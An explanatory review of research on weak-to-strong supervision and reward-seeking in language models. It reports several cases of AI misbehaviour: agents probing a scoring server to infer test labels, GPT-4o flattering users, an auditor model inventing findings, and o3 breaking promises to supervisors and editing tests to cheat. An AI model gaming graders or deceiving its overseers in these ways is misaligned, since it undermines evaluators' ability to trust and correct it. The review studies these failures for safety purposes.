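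Researchers call this easy-to-hard generalization, and they disagree about how well it works. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 study by Hase and colleagues in which models trained on easy questions did almost as well on a hard test as models trained on hard ones. Sun and colleagues (2024) found that reward models trained on easy problems generalized to harder ones, but models trained to write answers did not always do so.

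Kordi and colleagues tested this with a finer measure of difficulty. They collected the results of more than 4,000 language models on each of six datasets and fitted a formula from educational testing, in which a model of ability $\theta$ answers a question of difficulty $\beta$ correctly with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)}}$$

They sorted each dataset into ten groups by difficulty, fine-tuned a model on one group with correct labels, and tested it on the other nine. They repeated this with seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters.

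Models gained most on questions about as hard as the ones they had trained on. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, a model trained on the easiest group improved on the next few groups, but the benefit faded quickly from the middle of the range. When the gap in difficulty was large, training sometimes made a model worse. On ARC, training on one group hardly affected the others.

These experiments may understate what easy questions can teach. The models had already learned to follow instructions, which left less for fine-tuning to bring out, and each group contained only about 75 to 1,200 questions. Kordi and colleagues also found that human and model difficulty are only loosely related. They argue that earlier studies overestimated easy-to-hard generalization because their "easy" sets, chosen by human standards, included questions that were hard for models. This is a fair criticism of those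 studies as tests of generalization, but a human supervisor who labels only the questions people can check would also include some that are hard for models. The earlier results may therefore be a better guide to human supervision than the new ones.

Easy-to-hard generalization assumes that the gap in difficulty is small and that the student learns from the easy questions the rule the supervisor intends for the hard ones. Even perfect labels on the easy questions can't ensure the second condition, because both the human simulator and the direct translator fit them. Which one the student learns depends on its inductive biases.

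Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested how easily methods meant to detect truth can track something else instead. One method trained a linear classifier on a Llama model's activations for simple statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to judge much harder statements. Other methods used no correct labels. When the researchers added to grade-school mathematics problems a statement that a character agreed with one of the proposed solutions, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 points. Adding extra punctuation to one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points.

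Another test used public statements that had both a fact-check rating and a political leaning. Even when the question was whether a statement was true, nearly every method's answers matched the political leaning better than the fact-check rating. Canavan and colleagues did not test fine-tuning on weak labels, so their results don't show how often a strong student would make the same mistake.

Sometimes a very simple training set was enough. The classifier trained on number comparisons distinguished malicious computer commands from safe ones with an AUC of 0.87 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but only 0.67 in the 8-billion-parameter one. A developer could not have predicted which result to expect from the number comparisons.

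*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that nobody can measure how well a model generalizes to a task that nobody can evaluate. It proposes either understanding generalization well enough to predict the result, or improving evaluation of the hard task enough to check it. The second option can help even when there are too few good labels for training, since checking a result takes far fewer labels than training a model. Experts who can each spend a day on a question might label a hundred hard questions, enough for a test but not for a training set.

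### Skipping the supervisor where the student already knows

A supervisor is also unnecessary on questions that the strong model can already answer. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, try to identify these questions with a classifier called P(IK), short for the probability that "I know" the answer. They have the strong model answer questions from other datasets with known answers, then train the classifier to predict from a question whether the model's answer will be right.

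On the target task, the student trains on its own answer to a question if P(IK) is above 0.8. Otherwise, it trains on the weak label, adjusted slightly toward the labels of similar questions. For example, if the weak label is 0.9 and the labels of similar questions average 0.2, the adjusted label is $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.83$.

The student was Qwen-14B, and the table shows its PGR on three datasets of yes-or-no questions:

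| Supervisor | Dataset | Plain fine-tuning | Confidence loss | Selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SciQ | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| GPT-2 | BoolQ | 0.04 | −0.11 | 0.15 |
| GPT-2 | CosmosQA | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-1.8B | SciQ | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Qwen-1.8B | BoolQ | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Qwen-1.8B | CosmosQA | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.45 |

With the Qwen supervisor, removing the selection step lowered the PGR by 0.08 to 0.24, so most of the benefit on CosmosQA depended on that step. Like the confidence loss, the method lets the student train on its own answers, but it uses a classifier trained to predict when those answers are correct to decide, for each question, whether to use them. The classifier needed correct labels from other datasets, which plain fine-tuning didn't use, so part of the gain may come from this extra information.

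This selection has a drawback that the trust function doesn't share. It relies on the weak labels for questions the student doesn't know, where the student is least able to resist a wrong label, and those questions are often hard for the supervisor too. The classifier also can't help when the student is wrong but appears to know the answer, because the method then ignores the supervisor and trains the student on its own mistake.

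### An automated search for better methods

In the study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents searched for ways to raise the PGR. The three test tasks were choosing the better of two chat replies, checking solutions to math problems, and checking code. Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat supervised Qwen3-4B-Base, and each task's test data included questions that were harder than the training questions or came from a different source. On chat preferences, the agents reached a PGR of 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000, while the best method the researchers had tuned by hand reached 0.23.

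The study describes five of the agents' methods. Most of them estimate how far to trust each weak label:

- The highest-scoring of the five (PGR 0.93) searched the strong model's activations, without using labels, for a direction that separates true statements from false ones. It trained more often on examples where this direction and the weak label agreed, and then adjusted the student so that its verdicts stayed the same when the two replies swapped places.
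- One method (0.78) combined the weak label with the strong model's own opinion, weighted by an estimate of the supervisor's error rates on similar examples.
- Another (0.75) kept the half of the examples whose weak labels fitted best with the strong model's activations and with the labels of similar examples.
- A fourth (0.68) trained first on the half of the labels that the supervisor was most confident about, and then on all of them.
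- The last (0.62) softened the labels that the student had found hardest to learn in a trial run.

The second method uses Bayes' rule. Suppose the strong model gives reply A a 30% chance of being better than reply B, and the weak supervisor picks A. If the supervisor picks A 90% of the time when A is better and 10% of the time when B is better, the probability that A is better becomes $0.27/(0.27+0.07) = 0.79$. If those rates are 80% and 40%, it becomes $0.24/(0.24+0.28) = 0.46$, and the strong model still trains toward B. If the supervisor picks A equally often in both cases, the probability stays at 30%.

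The 0.97 probably overestimates how well the method would work elsewhere. The agents could submit predictions to the scoring server as often as they liked, so they were in effect tuning on the test set. Some tried many random seeds and kept the one that happened to score highest. Others worked out the correct labels of individual test examples by changing one prediction and seeing whether the PGR went up. Anthropic disqualified the cheating entries it detected.

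As a fairer test, the researchers applied two of the best methods to mathematics and coding tasks that the agents hadn't tuned them for, allowing changes to the methods' settings but not to the methods themselves. The best one reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, and the code result was still about twice the human-tuned one. The second reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's predictions before any training, which were much less accurate on code.

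The researchers also tried the Bayesian method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and its data on which replies people find helpful. The 0.5-point gain was within noise. Anthropic's announcement calls this the agents' most effective method, although it scored 0.78 in the original tests and other methods scored higher. The researchers attribute the production result to the strong model's preferences, which were too weak on that data to correct many labels. They measured these preferences only by having the model pick A or B in a single token, and suspect that letting it reason first would work better.

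Both failures show that these methods need a student whose own predictions are already informative, because the methods can determine when to ignore the supervisor only by comparing it with something better. A very capable model may meet this requirement on tasks that resemble its pretraining data, but is less likely to on the unfamiliar tasks where developers would most want help.

### Asking the supervisor for criticism

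A supervisor that can't tell whether an answer is right may still detect that the answer ignores one of the question's conditions. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the weak model as a critic. The strong model answers, the weak model comments on the answer, and the strong model revises it. Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters) critiqued Phi-4 (14 billion) on two of the three tests, and Qwen3-1.7B critiqued Qwen3-8B on the third.

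| Test | One attempt, alone | One attempt, revised | Any of 16 attempts right, alone | Any of 16 right, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 50.5% | 52.0% | 83.8% | 90.4% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 61.6% | 72.1% | 77.8% | 90.8% |
| AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 | 71.7% | 75.0% | 86.7% | 90.0% |

In the last two columns, a question counts as solved if any of the 16 answers is right, which helps a user only if there is a way to identify the right one. With a single attempt, the gains are small except on instruction following. The AIME gain is two problems out of 60.

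The researchers also reused bad critiques, choosing ones that had turned a right answer into a wrong one when available. On instruction-following tasks, the strong model still solved 88.0% within 16 attempts, keeping about 10 of the 13 points that ordinary critiques had added. Most of that gain may therefore come from making a second attempt, regardless of the critique's content. A run in which the strong model revised its answer without a critique would have tested this directly, but the study doesn't include one. On the science questions, bad critiques removed the whole gain, so the content did matter there.

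Jin and colleagues then trained the strong model to answer without the critic's help. In each round, the current version of the strong model writes eight answers to each question, the weak model critiques them, and the strong model revises them. The researchers keep a critique only if it is relevant and the revised answer is correct. They then train the strong model so that the words it chooses without the critique become more like those it chooses with the critique.

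On following instructions, average accuracy rose from 61.6% to 68.7% and was still at that level at the end of training. On science questions, it rose from 38.2% to 42.7% after six rounds but fell back to 39.3% by the tenth. The study's headline gain for science is measured at the peak, but a developer who trained for all ten rounds would have kept a gain of only about one point. There were only 129 training questions and 121 test questions.

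The critic never scores answers, so the model can't exploit it in the usual way, by earning reward for wrong answers that the critic scores highly. But the filter checks whether the revised answer is correct, so the method needs the correct answer to every training question. A developer with those answers could use them directly as the reward. The training results don't include a run that does this, so they don't show how much the weak critic added.

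Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, use a different part of a weak model's signal. They start with a small model that has improved through reinforcement learning, and transfer to a stronger model only what that training changed. For each token $v$ that the strong model might write next, the signal is

$$r(v) = \log P_{\text{after}}(v) - \log P_{\text{before}}(v)$$

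where both probabilities come from the small model. Suppose reinforcement learning raised the small model's probability of writing a certain token from 0.1 to 0.2, and the strong model already gives it 0.5. Imitating the small model would pull the strong one down toward 0.2. The change is positive, at 0.69, so transferring it pushes the strong model up instead.

In their experiment, reinforcement learning raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's AIME 2024 score from 28.5% to 51.3%. A 7-billion-parameter student's score fell from 56.7% to about 50% when it imitated the small model, but rose to 63.1% when it learned only from the change that reinforcement learning had made to the small model. The small model had trained on correct answers, so the experiment tested a weak supervisor but not an unreliable grader. If the small model had learned to exploit a flawed grader, the change would have included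 the exploit.

### Confident errors and changing answers

Every filter of this kind can fail when the supervisor is confident but wrong. Suppose the hurried reviewer labels 1,000 programs and gets 300 wrong, 200 through slips and 100 because the reviewer is sure that sorting a list and taking a middle element gives the median. A filter that relies on confidence might keep 500 labels, of which 400 are right, 10 are slips and 90 are the median mistake. The share of wrong labels has fallen from 30% to 20%, but the share with the median mistake has risen from 10% to 18%. In the tests by Burns and colleagues, students mostly removed random errors by themselves and copied those that followed a pattern. The filter would therefore have removed mostly errors that did little harm, while making the harmful median mistake a larger share of the training labels.

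The Llama experiment is consistent with this, since the student trained on the supervisor's most confident answers did slightly worse than the one trained on its unfiltered answers. Trust functions did much better because they were trained on examples of the supervisor's answers marked right or wrong. They can recognize a confident error only if those examples included similar errors, and on the hardest Omni-MATH problems most of the answers they trusted were wrong.

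Agreement between supervisors has the same weakness. *DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) labels steps of reasoning about biology with several weak methods. A language model judges each step under three prompts, and other models try to finish the reasoning from there to see whether they reach the known final answer. The reliability of a step's label is one minus the variance of these verdicts, so a unanimous verdict scores 1 and a four-to-one split scores 0.84. A second score averages the reliability of the 20 most similar steps. Training can then leave out labels with low scores.

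Both scores measure agreement among the methods, not correctness. If every method shares a misconception about how two genes interact, the steps that depend on it get the highest possible scores, and so do their neighbors. Goel and colleagues found that the errors of more capable models overlap more, so unanimous mistakes may become more common as developers use better models as supervisors.

Filters also need to recognize questions that have no reliable answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political opinions, which are neither true nor false. A good method would give extreme scores to the solutions and middling scores to the opinions. They measured what share of the variation in scores came from the mathematics, where 50% means that scores varied equally on both. No method that lacked correct labels from these two kinds of question reached 60%, even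 when it judged the mathematics well. A developer who kept only high-confidence answers would therefore keep many of the opinions.

These failures concern labels that are fixed before training. If developers use reinforcement learning and score the policy's own answers, the filter must also work on answers it wasn't trained on. A trust function learns from the supervisor's activations on answers that the supervisor wrote. If it scored the policy's answers, it would be a grader, and the policy could learn to write answers that the function wrongly trusts. The function's accuracy before the policy is trained would be a poor guide to its accuracy afterward, because training makes the errors it trusts more common. Egashira and colleagues found the same problem with other graders.

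Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoid this by fixing the selection in advance. As a result, the student learns only from answers the weak supervisor could produce, and mostly from easy ones. In chess, they reduce this limitation by using each trained student as the next supervisor and filtering again at each step. The final 14-billion-parameter model scored 48.2%, against 44.1% when the smallest model supervised it directly. Without the filter, the same chain scored only 39.1%. But each new supervisor has different activations and makes different errors, so each step needs its own trust function and a supply of puzzles with known solutions.

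Jin and colleagues reapply their filter to each round's answers, so it keeps up with training, but this requires correct answers to check against.

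## What training at AI companies has shown

The experiments so far mostly trained small policies, usually each against a single grader. Companies train much larger models against many graders at once and publish little about how they do it. Most of what is known comes from the developers, who choose which episodes to describe. They seldom train a second copy of the model on a correct reward, as Wen and colleagues did, so it is usually impossible to tell which part of the training caused a problem. There is even less evidence on training with fixed weak labels. In Anthropic's test of it on a production model, the gain was within noise.

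### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the company uses reinforcement learning with several reward signals, which cover qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like a reply. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been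 holding sycophancy in check".

The company didn't publish the weights of its signals, but a hypothetical calculation shows how harmless-looking changes can add up. Suppose a flattering reply scores 0.2 lower than an honest one on the primary signal and 0.3 higher on signals that favor agreeable replies. If the agreeable signals have a share $w$ of the total weight, flattery changes the reward by

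$$0.3w - 0.2(1-w) = 0.5w - 0.2$$

Flattery earns less than honesty until $w$ reaches 0.4. Two changes that each add 0.25 to $w$ would pass if tested separately, but together they make flattery earn more than honesty. Flattery also works on almost any question, so it is an answer-tied error, the kind that training spreads most easily.

OpenAI's tests didn't catch the change. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of the ones it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong. By Sunday, April 27, two days of monitoring had shown the problem. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on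 Monday, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. Its metrics included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, users' preferences between replies and how much they used the model. A model that had learned to get thumbs-up clicks would do well on the test whether or not its replies were good for people. The expert testers used a different standard, and only they noticed something wrong before the release.

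The episode supports the view that ordinary users are weak graders of some qualities even when they are able to judge those qualities, because a click records only their reaction. This weakness differs from that of a reviewer who can't follow the code, and using more knowledgeable graders wouldn't necessarily fix it.

But the episode can't show how much of the change the clicks caused. OpenAI changed several things at once, described its assessment as early, and published neither measurements of sycophancy before and after nor results for a version trained without the new signal. The company said that user memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI also monitored user feedback, among other signals, after the release, so users' comments may have helped expose a fault that their clicks had encouraged.

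### An auditor that invented findings

Anthropic has published a study that does compare rewards. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smaller models, to investigate other models for hidden behavior. They first tried two rewards that scored each investigation on its own. One measured how concerning the findings were, and the other was a yes-or-no reward on models in which the researchers had planted a behavior. Haiku learned to exploit both by manufacturing alarming findings or stating conclusions it hadn't established.

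They then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model in the same scenario. This method proved more robust, probably because the judge now weighs an invented finding against another account of the same evidence. They also had to include models with nothing planted in them, because without them the auditor raised too many false alarms. When half the training used such models, Haiku's audit quality reached 72.7, above the 68.0 of the much larger Claude Opus 4.6, and its score for avoiding false alarms stayed at 99.6. The starting model was the same throughout, so the difference came from how the researchers set up the grading.

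### Teaching o3 what its grader wants

Neither case shows whether the model knew that something was grading it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tried to measure this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) and a longer paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They call a model reward-seeking if it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. When the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeker behaves identically to a model that follows the developers' intentions, so the experiment made the grader's rewards conflict with those intentions.

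Researchers used four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one reinforcement-learning run that trained capabilities and included no safety training. They changed each version's beliefs by fine-tuning it on invented memos, articles and style guides. For example, one copy of the model learned that the grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and that users prefer ordinary loops. A second copy learned the reverse. The documents described only what the grader rewarded and what users preferred, and never showed an AI system acting on that information.

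If $R$ is how often a copy uses some feature, such as comprehensions, the grader gap is

$$R(\text{grader wants it, users don't}) - R(\text{users want it, grader doesn't})$$

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. Teaching a model what only one party wants doesn't work, because the model may infer that the others want the same thing. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favored comprehensions, inferred that the leadership would agree, and started using them.

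The full experiment crossed three neutral choices of coding style with every pairing of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. It used 36 fine-tuned models for each of the four versions of o3. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in favor of the grader rose during training in all three of the grader's pairings, while the gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. Later versions are therefore unlikely to have simply been better at learning from documents, since that should have widened every gap. The increase was clear on short Python tasks, but smaller and sometimes uncertain on longer programming exercises.

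The researchers then tested honesty instead of coding style. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish the task. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

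| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's 87% was close to its rate before it saw any documents. Learning that the grader rewarded finishing the task changed little, as one would expect if the model already assumed this, but learning that the grader rewarded honesty nearly stopped it from breaking promises. The early version broke its promise less often after either set of documents, and the researchers suspect that reading so much about honesty made the subject more prominent to the model. In a second test, where the model could falsify regulatory reports, the gap between the two sets of documents was again small for the early version and large for the late version.

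### Modelling the grader or following a habit

*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026), a note by one of the study's co-authors, distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking, or exploiting a grader. A well-known game-playing program learned to drive its boat in circles for points, exploiting its reward without any concept of a grader. A coding model that could cheat on its tests but refrains because it expects the grader to notice is seeking reward without exploiting anything.

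How often o3 broke its promise depended on what the documents said about the grader, which rules out a simple habit of finishing every task by any means. But after many coding tasks, a model might still learn to give extra weight to any statement about what earns points, without working out how the grading is done or where it fails. The researchers' definition requires the model to represent its grader, but the experiment measures only whether its behavior follows its beliefs about the grader.

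Some evidence suggests more than such a habit. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had separately trained gpt-oss-120b to cheat at programming by editing the tests. The documents never mentioned that trick, but the model's grader gap on comprehensions averaged 86 points, versus 33 for the original model. In Kimi K2.5, a second model that Redwood trained to cheat, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5, a model whose internal activations distinguished easier-to-exploit environments from harder ones. When Anthropic suppressed the model's representation of the grader, the model's behavior changed and its training reward fell.

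Models' written reasoning is a less reliable guide. In one transcript, which the researchers chose because it was striking, the late version of o3 recalled that the leadership considered lying a failure, worked out that the grader would only run unit tests, and broke its promise. On tests built to bring out reward-seeking, the early and late versions reasoned openly about graders in about the same share of transcripts, 30% to 32%, and acted to please them in 39% to 42%. Their sensitivity to beliefs about the grader, however, did change between the two stages.

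This distinction matters for weak supervision because a policy with a habit has to come across an exploitable answer by chance, while one that can work out what its grader will overlook could write such an answer deliberately, even for a grader it has never encountered. It would then no longer be safe to ignore exploitable patterns that the policy hardly ever wrote before training. The o3 experiment doesn't test this, because the documents told the models what the grader rewarded, so they didn't have to find its mistakes.

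The estimated probability that the average gap grew during training is almost 1, but this overstates the certainty, because it reflects the number of answers sampled from one training run and another run might give a different result. The method can also mismeasure whether a model favors the user or the grader. A model trained to please users still leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four evaluations, perhaps because the model it was built from already did. The change in the gap between versions of o3 is therefore more reliable than its size at any one stage.

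The study also has no control with a better grader. A reward-seeker can score well even with a perfect grader, so the results don't show whether errors in o3's grading made the tendency stronger.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. This could mean that the tendency depends on how a company trains its model. But Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times to get reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model may only mean the method wasn't well adapted to it.

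### Why a tendency spreads during training

A reward can make a behavior more common without targeting it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how natural selection changes a trait in a population. In its simplest form, suppose that training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor $w$, and let $z$ be 1 for answers that have the trait and 0 for the others. The share of answers with the trait then changes by

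$$\Delta\bar{z} = \frac{\text{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar{w}}$$

where bars mark averages over the policy's answers and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when answers with the trait tend to have a higher $w$.

For example, suppose 10% of a policy's solutions include a comment on what the grader will check. The grader accepts 60% of those and 50% of the rest, and each round of training makes accepted solutions 1.5 times as likely relative to rejected ones. The share with the comment rises by only 0.36 percentage points in the first round, but if the acceptance rates stay the same, about half of all solutions will include it after 56 rounds. This can happen even if the comment doesn't cause acceptance and is just more common in careful solutions. The equation's estimates closely matched the changes that Soubki and colleagues measured in language models trained with GRPO.

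Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, has a similar aim. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and tests it on several reinforcement-learning setups. People have mostly argued about these pressures in words, which makes their claims hard to test. A blog post, *Physics of RL*, hypothesizes that one such pressure is variety, with more varied reinforcement learning making reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

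A simplified calculation shows why this could happen. Suppose 1,000 training updates are available, and every 100 updates double how often a policy uses a strategy that earns reward. A trick that works in only one environment starts out in 1% of answers there, while reward-seeking, which works in every environment, starts out in 0.01%.

- With one environment, the trick and reward-seeking grow at the same rate, and the trick takes over because it starts 100 times more common.
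- With ten environments and 100 updates in each, every local trick doubles once, to 2%. Reward-seeking benefits from all 1,000 updates, doubles ten times and reaches about 10%.

The toy model in *Physics of RL* shows the same pattern. Enough variety in training made reward-seeking dominate, however rare it was at the start, and the variety required followed an approximate power law. Developers can add environments with different graders to stop a policy from specializing in one grader's mistakes, but by this argument, doing so also favors a policy that works out what each grader rewards.

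The argument depends on updates in one environment carrying over to others. If they didn't carry over at all, reward-seeking in the example would double only once and end at 0.02%. A reader commenting on *Physics of RL* similarly argues that the general strategy gains only if it transfers better than the local skills can be learned. The reader also suggests rewarding answers for staying on task instead of rewarding only the result, which would reduce the advantage of thinking about the grader, but calls this a stopgap.

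The upward trend in o3 fits the hypothesis but doesn't test it, because the four versions received different amounts of training. A direct test would train two copies of one model with the same amount of computation, one on a few environments and the other on many, and compare their grader gaps. The copies should also have similar accuracy on the true task. Otherwise a larger gap might reflect differences in what the copies had learned about programming rather than in how varied their training was.
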